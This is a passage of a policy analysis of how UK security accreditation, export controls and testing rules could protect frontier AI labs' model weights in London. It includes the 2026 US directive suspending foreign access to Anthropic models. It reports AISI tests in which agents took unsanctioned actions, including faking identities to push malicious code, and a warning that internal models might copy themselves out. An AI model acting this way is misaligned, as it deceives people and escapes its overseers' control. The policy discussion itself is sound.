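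In September 2024, the AUKUS leaders said they were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about working together on Pillar II. Canada could join a project without joining the licence-free community. For Canada to get the same American exemption, Congress would have to change the law, and Canada might have to tighten its own controls as Australia did.

### What a closed community can replace

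AUKUS shows that governments can approve a firm once instead of approving each of its transfers. Close alliances and recognised clearances had not been enough for this. The governments made the change only after the United States judged its partners' laws strict enough, and they kept licences for the items they considered most sensitive.

A similar community for AI companies could let vetted labs exchange model weights while keeping other buyers out. But the British checks focus on whether a firm might divert technology, rather than whether hackers could steal it. When a company asked the three governments to harmonise their cyber security standards, the State Department replied that this was outside its rule's scope. A community for model weights would need a common standard, because every new member with a copy would give thieves another place to attack.

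## Frontier labs in London and the rules that reach them now

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research staff in London. None of them needs a Facility Security Clearance (FSC) to develop or sell commercial models there. The British rules that apply to them today are mostly laws against theft, regulations aimed at other businesses, or advice. The US government imposed the most sudden restriction on any of these offices in 2026.

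### Staff, work and weights

Google DeepMind began in London and has the longest history there. BIG's *Google Names New London Headquarters ‘Platform 37’* (2026), an announcement by the architects, describes an 11-storey building at King's Cross that DeepMind staff and other Google teams would start moving into that summer. Particle.news' *OpenAI Elevates London to Its Biggest Research Hub Outside the U.S*, an automated news summary, puts DeepMind's workforce at roughly 2,000 but gives no separate figure for London.

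OpenAI's London operation is smaller but growing. It had around 30 researchers in February 2026, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Their work included the coding assistant Codex and GPT-5.2. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts OpenAI's total London staff at about 200, including engineers, salespeople and policy staff, and says the new office will have room for 544.

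Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, about 60 of them safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Anthropic's new office will hold around 800 people. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* places Meta in the same district.

A lab with many staff in London may not keep its model weights there. Researchers in King's Cross can train or study a model over a network while every copy stays in an American data centre. OpenAI has paused its main British data centre project, but a lab can rent computers in Britain from a cloud company. Officials considering a clearance would need to know where the copies are and which London staff can access them.

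Officials would also need to know which legal entity was applying. OpenAI's European headquarters are in Dublin, for example, so officials would have to find out who employs the London researchers and which companies control that employer.

Britain may get a frontier developer with closer ties to the defence industry. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Defence contractors already know how to handle classified material, so they might find it easier than a commercial lab would to build a model under government security rules.

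### Agreements with the government

The UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These are statements of intent on matters such as public services and security research, and are not legally binding.

The labs work most closely with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Under voluntary agreements, it examines many models before release. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI researchers non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

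Whether any of this work requires an FSC depends on whether the lab has to keep secret material in its own building.

| Work with the government | Would the lab need an FSC? |
|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | No |
| Voluntary testing by AISI | Not normally, because the lab is giving information to the government |
| AISI sends SECRET findings for the lab to keep in London | Yes |
| A department buys a commercial model for OFFICIAL work | No |
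| Lab staff adapt a model inside a government building, using SECRET data | No, but the staff need vetting |
| The lab does the same work in its own London office | Yes |

Cleared firms must keep their status quiet, so a lab's failure to mention a clearance is not evidence that it lacks one.

### What the existing rules require

The table separates rules that bind a lab from rules that bind other parties. Investment review is also binding, but it applies only to acquisitions.

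| Rule or advice | Is it binding? | Effect on a lab's model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the NCSC | No | Helps a lab that chooses to follow it |
| National Security Act 2023 | Yes, on everyone | Punishes theft for a foreign power, but sets no security standard |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Yes, on essential services and some digital services | Probably little, unless the lab also runs a service they cover |
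| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not until it becomes law and its provisions take effect | Could regulate data centres and some suppliers |
| Export controls | Yes, on exporters | Can require a licence for some transfers, but do not set general security rules for labs |
| Procurement guidance of June 2026 | Addressed to government buyers | May influence the contract terms a lab is offered |

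The NPSA, which is part of MI5, advises on physical and personnel security, and the NCSC advises on cyber security. Their joint Secure Innovation guidance is for technology companies that might interest hostile states. Labs have no legal duty to follow it.

Section 2 of the National Security Act, one of two relevant offences in the Act, covers obtaining or disclosing a trade secret for a foreign power without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Unpublished weights should qualify as a trade secret, because their economic value depends partly on keeping them from competitors. But when the theft happens wholly abroad, the offence applies only if a UK person, which includes a British company, possesses or controls the secret. A spy who copied weights from an American parent's servers in Texas might therefore not be covered, even if the London office had helped to train the model.

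Section 1 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and covers "protected information", which doesn't have to be classified. Information qualifies if people restrict access to it to protect the UK's safety or interests, or could reasonably be expected to. Prosecutors could argue that this includes the weights of a model that can break into computer networks. They would also have to prove that the defendant acted for a purpose he knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the UK. Neither offence requires the lab to make theft difficult.

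British export controls cover listed goods, software and technology. Officials can also require a licence for unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

### Government purchasing as a security tool

The UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), issued to central government buyers on 19 June, names AI as one of four sectors critical to national security, along with shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure. It tells departments to assess national security risks and consult the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology before making certain AI purchases worth £5 million or more.

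These purchases include AI hardware, AI in critical national infrastructure, and AI that processes sensitive or personal information. Buyers must estimate spending over the whole life of the contract, including usage charges. A department that expected to pay £100,000 a month for a model handling health records would spend £6 million over five years, so the guidance would apply.

A department can exempt a contract from some or all of the usual competition and transparency rules where national security justifies it. It must decide case by case, record its reasons and respect trade agreements, so it cannot use the exemption just to favour a British supplier. The guidance does not prescribe security controls for model weights, so a department would have to write them into the contract, and those controls would apply only to a supplier that wanted the department's business.

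### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations (UK government, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that it would extend regulation to data centres, managed service providers and designated "critical suppliers". A data centre that hosted a lab's weights could therefore acquire new security duties even if the lab did not. Many of the changes would need secondary legislation to take effect.

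Ministers added AI to the bill after AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems during tests. They tabled an amendment on 19 October 2026 to help the government investigate AI cyber incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Commentators disagree about how far the amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The bill could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model.

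In *Cyber security*, Miller describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company works on AI security, thinks this is too weak because companies still wouldn't have to report near misses. Telecompaper's summary is closer to Miller's reading than to Smith's. On either reading, the clause mainly covers what AI systems do, so a foreign spy who secretly copied a lab's weights might never cause the kind of incident it describes.

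The Lords added the AI clause, and MPs have since debated it. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

### Research on secure AI infrastructure

The UK government has done more on the security of model weights through research than through regulation. In January 2026, it asked companies and academics how to protect AI computing systems (*Secure AI infrastructure*, 2026). The call listed theft of model weights first among the possible results of an attack. The call is part of a research program run jointly by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI and the NCSC.

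The program's eight initial research areas include several of the gaps that cyber security certification leaves open:

- hardware that protects data while a chip is using it
- controls that make weights harder to copy and confirm that a system is running the approved version
- monitoring of the fast connections between AI chips, to detect intruders moving through a cluster or removing data
- defences against customers who try to extract information about a model through its answers
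- controlled links between systems with different levels of security

The last of these is a familiar technique in classified work. A lab might use it to pass customers' questions and the model's answers through a narrow, monitored connection while keeping the weights on a separate system. It is difficult to do this without making the service too slow, and the government asked respondents about performance and cost as well as security.

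The call, which closed on 28 February 2026, asked for unclassified responses of up to five pages. It was not a tender or a funding competition. Officials planned to use the responses to choose research priorities and design technical pilots, and said they might publish a short summary. The call does not require anyone to adopt the controls it mentions. Its main value for a future accreditation scheme is that it could help show which protections work on a large AI cluster, since inspectors cannot sensibly demand protections that nobody has shown to work there.

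### Should testing be compulsory?

AISI's testing depends on developers' cooperation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that the government's approach could eventually include legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. He later told Reuters that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer gave adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

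AISI's tests gave supporters of legislation new evidence. Its researchers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of that month's 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried and failed to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so ordinary customers should see such behaviour less often.

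These results support testing before release, but they also show that testing needs secure facilities of its own. A law would have to specify whether AISI tests only the underlying model or also an agent with internet access, passwords and software tools.

Compulsory testing might make some companies release models later in Britain or not at all. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office already has published legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. But those powers may not explain the EU's higher rate, because the EU has many other rules for technology companies.

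In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government has since promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The money will pay for more testing but does not give AISI a right to demand models.

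Labour MP Alex Sobel went further in September with a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the bill's second reading was due on 13 November and that it was unlikely to progress much without government support.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He plans to pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, also report that he is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI. He has not announced a date for compulsory testing in Britain.

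Testing a model's behaviour does not show whether its weights are secure. AISI could examine a model thoroughly and find its behaviour acceptable while the developer kept the weights on a badly protected server. A testing law would protect weights only if Parliament also gave inspectors the power to examine the developer's security.

### The American directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Its other models stayed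 available.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. It argued that the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon. The government gave Anthropic no detailed written explanation, so outsiders have had to judge the dispute largely from the company's account.

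Under the order, British researchers in a London office lost permission to use the models, but its wording did not cover their American colleagues. Long residence in the UK or a British clearance would have made no difference. The order also covered British staff at AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

Officials first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). They then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5.

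RUSI argues that the episode showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight, and would encourage them to develop their own or rely on models with published weights. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A lab that could separate users by nationality might have kept its American customers online, but its British ones would still have lost access.

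Washington could do this because Anthropic is an American company, wherever its employees work. City AM reports that British officials had courted Anthropic after its earlier disputes with the US government, but the parent company would remain under American jurisdiction even with a larger London office. The US government could send a similar order to Google, though lawyers might dispute whether it covered a model that Google DeepMind had developed and kept in London.

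The US government may also be able to restrict access without a formal order. In September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote in a published letter that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5.1 was not available to any organisation outside the US. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes a wider American block on foreign testers as fact, but British ministers never confirmed one.

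On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government and warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

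## What accreditation would require of a London AI lab

Suppose an American AI company employs 500 people in London through a British subsidiary. Its main model answers questions from the public over the internet and has two terabytes of weights. The American parent owns the weights and keeps five copies, three in its own data centres in the United States and two in a cloud provider's data centre in Britain. Sixty of the London staff can copy the weights, as can 40 administrators in California who manage the British servers remotely.

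Ministers want to protect the weights by accrediting the lab under the existing rules for a Facility Security Clearance (FSC). The table compares how those rules would work for this purpose and for an ordinary SECRET contract. Its verdicts are inferences from the published rules, and officials might reach different ones.

| Gate | Ordinary SECRET contract | The lab's commercial weights |
|---|---|---|
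| Sponsor | Fits | Fails, because no department has placed work involving them |
| Classification | Fits | Fails, because they belong to the parent and are unclassified |
| Site | Fits | Fits after change in Britain; fails for the American copies |
| Board | Fits | Fits after change, if the directors gain power over the British copies |
| Researchers | Fits | Fits after change, if ministers extend vetting to certain posts |
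| Network | Fits | Fails unless officials accept a controlled link to the public |
| Remote work | Fits | Fits after change, with engineers on site at all hours |

### The sponsor and the secret

The lab fails the first requirement, having a sponsor, because its commercial model involves no classified work. A small SECRET contract would give it a sponsor, but the inspection would not cover the weights. To protect the weights, the government would have to let a department sponsor a firm because of what the firm already owns.

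Classification is harder to fix, because the weights are not the government's to classify. Parliament would probably have to give ministers the power to mark them SECRET. The American parent might then need British permission to show the model to its own staff, though the company could escape that power by deleting its British copies.

The Ministry of Defence's method of classifying equipment suits a model better, because it can classify parts of the same item differently. A radio transmitter's frequency can be secret while its casing is unclassified. Similarly, a Security Aspects Letter for the lab could classify the model's weights and leave its answers unclassified.

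| Part of the system | Possible treatment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the public model | Protect as if SECRET | They must stay loaded on servers that customers can reach |
| Unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Protect at least as strictly | Researchers use them every day |
| Partly trained versions | Protect like finished weights | Training produces new ones constantly |
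| Training methods | Limit to people who need them | Researchers carry them in their heads |
| Answers to customers | Leave open | A rival can train its own model on them |

The comparison with the transmitter does not hold for the model's answers, because a rival can learn from them, whereas a transmitter's casing reveals nothing about its frequency.

The lab could issue such a letter to itself, much as the draft SL5 standard lets a company designate its own protected information. The lab would then have rules for its staff, but no government inspector would enforce them.

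### The office, the data centre or both

The lab would need to clear its data centre, and also its office if researchers there can open the weights or download a model's internal calculations. If the office had only terminals for querying the model, inspectors could reasonably leave it out and focus on the server halls.

The cloud provider would need its own clearance, because its engineers can enter the data halls and replace drives. Those engineers would need vetting, and the lab's servers would need a locked area separate from other customers' servers. Large defence suppliers already accept similar conditions, so these would suit a cloud provider once officials have a reason to apply them.

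The three American copies are a bigger problem, since British inspectors have no authority over them. Suppose each of the five copies has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen is then 9.6%. If accreditation cut the risk for each British copy to 0.5%, that chance would fall only to 6.8%, and it would fall less if thieves deterred from the British copies targeted those in Texas instead. Deleting one American copy and one British copy would reduce it further, to 5.9%, without any accreditation.

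### A British board for an American asset

If the subsidiary has five directors and only one is British, it needs to replace two of the Americans with British residents. The parent could arrange this quickly, but it would do little to protect the weights. The parent owns the weights and its administrators in California control the servers, so the British directors could not stop it from copying the weights elsewhere.

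The rule would have more effect if the parent gave the subsidiary real control over the British copies, for example by agreeing that nobody may move or export a copy without approval from a cleared employee in London. An American-style proxy agreement would go further by removing the parent from the subsidiary's decisions. Few companies would accept this for the product that earns most of their money.

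### Staff, outside testers and AI agents

As in the earlier example of 500 researchers, the lab could fill its 60 sensitive posts with people it could get cleared within a year. Ministers would first have to accept that access to unclassified weights justifies vetting.

The Californian administrators are harder to clear. Britain can recognise American clearances, but these administrators probably have none because they have no classified American contract. The lab would do better to end their access and move their work to London.

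Independent testers need access too, and they work for other organisations. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, propose rules for them based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They use three access levels (AL):

- AL1: the tester can ask the model questions and read its answers
- AL2: the tester also gets partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune it
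- AL3: the tester gets full access, including the weights and training data

They rate the risks of seven types of access. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft, while asking the model questions carries a medium risk because a tester could train a copy on the answers. They consider changing the internals the most dangerous overall, since a tester could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw.

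The proposed controls include secure hardware, systems that prevent exports, screening of testers' staff and passwords that expire automatically. Labs would also assess a testing organisation's security before letting it in. An AL3 tester at the hypothetical lab should therefore work inside the cleared site, while an AL1 tester could stay outside.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and Google, which has an interest in how much access testers get, supported the project. The framework also excludes testing by government regulators. It works through contracts, so a lab could still refuse a tester it disliked. The framework is useful for accreditation because it separates testers who could steal the weights from those who could not, which a single clearance for all testers would not do.

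AI agents are another kind of insider. An agent that maintains the lab's servers has passwords, just as an engineer does. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that labs use internally, warns that such a model could try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Vetting officers cannot check an agent's background or watch for money troubles, so the lab would have to limit what the agent's accounts can do and require a cleared person to approve any action involving the weights.

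### A secret model with millions of customers

Officials would not normally let strangers send messages to a SECRET network, but the lab's business depends on it. The best compromise is probably a gateway that passes only questions in and answers out, with a hardware limit on the speed of outgoing data.

Text answers are small enough to make this plausible. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so ten million answers a day total 30 gigabytes, an average of 2.8 megabits per second. A gateway limited to 10 megabits per second could carry them with room for busy hours. A thief who used all the spare capacity would need nearly 26 days to remove two terabytes. If the service and the limit were both ten times larger, the thief would need only about two and a half days. Images and video would require higher limits still.

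Some of these controls already exist. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic describes limits on outgoing data and a system that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic enforces the data limits through its network, whereas RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware, which an intruder would find harder to switch off.

The cost depends partly on whether the lab can add these protections to a running cluster. In January 2026, when the UK government sought views on secure AI infrastructure, it asked which measures operators could retrofit and which they would have to build in from the start. If the gateway needed new buildings or chips, the lab might reasonably ask to protect only its next cluster.

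The 440 London employees who cannot copy the weights could use the model from home, as customers do. The other 60 would have to handle the weights on site. Because the model is available to the public all night, some engineers would have to be there at all hours. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week would take nearly five people working 35 hours each.

### How much safer the weights would be

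*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs broadly at SL3 on RAND's scale. That rating may be too high. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. The essay does not report that they took the model's weights.

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI), has also warned that labs' protections could not prevent hostile states from stealing unreleased models, according to UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and AI safety*, which summarises a Guardian report. He pointed to outside researchers who had tested OpenAI's systems under an ethical hacking programme and reported that a potentially broad range of information was accessible. OpenAI replied that it protects its models with several layers of security, including encryption and constant monitoring.

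Accreditation would help most where an attack depends on people or buildings.

| Route to the weights | What accreditation would add | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bribed or threatened employee | Police and MI5 record checks, and a duty to watch for warning signs | A trusted engineer who can copy the weights alone |
| Break-in or planted device | Inspected locks and alarms, and escorted visitors | The American data centres |
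| Careless contractor | Official approval before the contractor gets access | Contractors who work only for the parent |
| Hacking by a foreign state | An approved network and regular inspections | Unknown software flaws, and weights that sit unencrypted on chips |
| Systematic questions from a customer | Very little | Imitation of the model |

The lab's vetting and physical security in Britain could therefore approach SL4. The company as a whole would not, because an attacker needs only one copy of the model and could steal it elsewhere. If the lab also installed the gateway, ended remote administration and required two people to approve every copy, its British servers could plausibly reach SL4. SL5 would be harder to reach because it calls for Top Secret protection, and this lab would be accredited only for SECRET.

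### A separate unit for government work

The simplest design would require no change in the law. The lab would set up a small unit with its own floor, isolated servers and a British management board, and a government department would sponsor the unit for a classified contract. The lab would pay for computers that its commercial customers could not use and would presumably recover the cost through the contract price.

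The main objection is that a spy could ignore the unit and steal nearly the same model from the commercial side. Supporters could reply that the unit would still protect the government's data and that inspectors would learn from it how a large model works in practice. These are good reasons to build the unit, but they do not answer the objection.

A more useful version would also hold the lab's most dangerous internal models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stricter security for these first, and its list includes:

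- models without safeguards, which researchers use for testing
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly, so that they can study the behaviour
- models for the company's own work, such as AI research
- models with fewer restrictions for approved specialists, for example in cyber security

The lab would list all its internal models, assess what a thief could do with each, and protect the riskiest to roughly SL4. Most of these models have no public users, so it could isolate them much more easily than its main product. The essay also recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, because researchers who find the rules unbearable may leave.

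The protection would weaken when the lab released a model, since its weights would then move to connected servers. A version without safeguards may also share most of its weights with a public model, so a thief could steal the public one and remove the safeguards. The proposal is strongest for models well ahead of anything on sale.

### Voluntary membership

Britain could instead copy Australia and let labs apply for membership without a contract. Ministers could probably create the scheme through policy, though they would have to extend government vetting to designated posts at member labs. Australia's four areas of security would transfer well, but each lab's security level would have to be based on the value of its model weights, because there would be no classified material to base it on.

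Australia's program gives a rough guide to what accreditation would cost the British government. Its 2021–22 budget comes to about A$18,000 for each member it had in December 2022. A frontier lab would cost far more to inspect than a typical defence supplier, but Britain would have only a few labs to inspect. The labs would pay for most of the security improvements themselves.

Labs with poor security could stay out. The government could encourage them to join by offering members services they cannot buy, such as MI5 record checks and briefings on current threats, and by requiring membership for large AI contracts. It would also have to let members advertise their status, which FSC holders cannot do. But membership would mean little without regular inspections, which were the weak point of the Australian scheme in its early years.

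### Registration triggered by technology

If the UK followed Canada's approach, Parliament would make it an offence to hold certain model weights without registering. Registered companies would have to assess their staff and admit inspectors. Parliament would also have to add a standard for network security, which the Canadian Act lacks. The rules would apply to cloud companies and researchers with copies of the weights as well as to labs, so this design would impose compliance costs on the most organisations.

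The main objection is that a lab could keep its weights abroad and serve British customers from there. Parliament could answer this by applying the duty to any company that offers a frontier model in Britain, wherever it keeps the weights.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian government plan, announced on 10 November, to regulate every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluations of their models and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government published the plan on the same day as its review of how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian health website.

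The Australian government has not yet defined which models the law will cover, set a start date or published a draft. It is also unclear whether anyone will inspect data centres, because the promised evaluations concern models. Even so, the plan could legally require a Sydney office's parent company to protect its model weights, which a British clearance for the London office would not do.

British plans are less definite. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promises support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. Verification could eventually cover claims about security, but the announcement does not require labs to make such claims.

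| What needs protection | Separate unit | Voluntary membership | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret government data at the lab | Yes | Only with further accreditation | Not its purpose |
| Commercial weights in Britain | No | If the lab joins | Yes |
| Copies in the United States | No | If the membership terms include them | Only if the duty applies to companies serving Britain |
| Weights at a lab that refuses to cooperate | No | No | Yes |

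Registration is the best long-term design because it is the only one that binds an unwilling lab. Membership could start sooner, since ministers would not have to wait for Parliament to define a frontier model. Inspectors could then learn which controls work on a large cluster before the law made them compulsory.

### Sharing the weights with Sydney and Toronto

If the company opened offices in Sydney and Toronto and wanted a copy of the weights in each country, the governments could handle this in three ways, all of which would require new decisions.

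The governments could classify the weights and use their existing security agreements. Each site would need a clearance from its own government, and those governments already know how to confirm clearances and arrange transport. But Britain would have to approve any further release of weights it had classified, including by the Toronto office. Under Canada's rule on parent companies, the American parent would need a recognised clearance or would have to agree to be excluded from a model it had built. Classification would suit a version trained on secret data much better than a commercial product.

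A new agreement for unclassified weights would avoid these problems. The three governments would have to agree on:

- which models it covers
- the minimum security for any site with a copy
- how soon they must tell each other about a theft
- when one of them may refuse or withdraw recognition

Australia's planned standards could be a starting point for the minimum. There has also been some progress on sharing information. According to Telecompaper, the British government wants to limit international sharing under its cyber security bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This would allow sharing with Sydney and Toronto. However, the countries have made little progress on recognising each other's cyber security certificates, although that is a much easier task.

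The third option is to follow the AUKUS model and create a closed group of vetted companies that exchange weights freely. Canada is not a member of AUKUS, but it would have to be a full member of this group for the Toronto office to take part.

AI companies already run similar groups for model access. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that Anthropic planned to work with American officials to offer Mythos 5 to more domestic and overseas partners through Glasswing, its cyber defence project for vetted organisations. These partners can use the model but do not receive its weights, so they pose less risk than members of a weight-sharing group would.

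Such a group would also give governments power over competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. A small lab that could not afford the entry requirements could make a similar complaint. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the problem.

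### Who inspects, and who judges the owners

Each government would probably inspect the sites on its own territory, as it does now. In Britain, the Industry Security Assurance Centre knows how to inspect buildings, while AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre know more about models and networks, so a joint team would make sense. The team could also accept technical evidence that servers are running approved software and weights. The UK government calls this attestation and is researching it. Australian and Canadian inspectors could join some visits so that their governments would not have to rely entirely on a British certificate.

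Each country would apply its own ownership test. If Britain accepted the parent's investors and Canada did not, the London site could keep its copy and the Toronto site would get none. If all three offices shared a model, the strictest government's test would in effect apply to all of them. One country could save the others work by examining the parent and sending them its findings, but each would probably insist on the right to refuse a copy on its own soil.

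The United States is best placed to examine an American parent's shareholders. But its allies are also concerned that the American government itself might give the parent an unwelcome order, a risk the United States is poorly placed to assess.

### If Washington objects

The order that Anthropic received in June 2026 shows how this could happen. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the order required a licence for exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and access by foreigners, backed by civil and criminal penalties.

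If the hypothetical company received the same letter, it would need a licence to send a new version of the model to London, and its British researchers would need one to use the copy already there. British accreditation would not exempt the company from either requirement. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that such controls can apply when foreign staff reach a model indirectly, through internal tools or agents that send it requests automatically. The London office might therefore have to check much of its ordinary software for such access.

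*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models. Anthropic could have challenged the order, but it complied at once and negotiated. The government withdrew the controls after the company agreed to detect security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards and releases for future models. A lab with similar commitments might consult Washington before accepting British conditions on its weights.

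Britain could not solve this by keeping the copies in its data centre. The parent could face penalties if its staff ran the servers, and the subsidiary would have to choose between obeying its owner and obeying its host government. A British law requiring the lab to keep the model available would make that conflict worse.

The better course is to include the United States in the agreement. The United States could grant a standing licence for accredited sites in the three allied countries and promise notice and written reasons before suspending it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports letting the government block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Promising written reasons would be a step towards such a process.

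American officials would probably insist on keeping an emergency power, as they kept exclusions from the AUKUS exemption. Even a limited promise would be an improvement for Britain, because a lab cannot plan a data centre around summit diplomacy. When AISI regained early access to American models in October, the AI minister credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.
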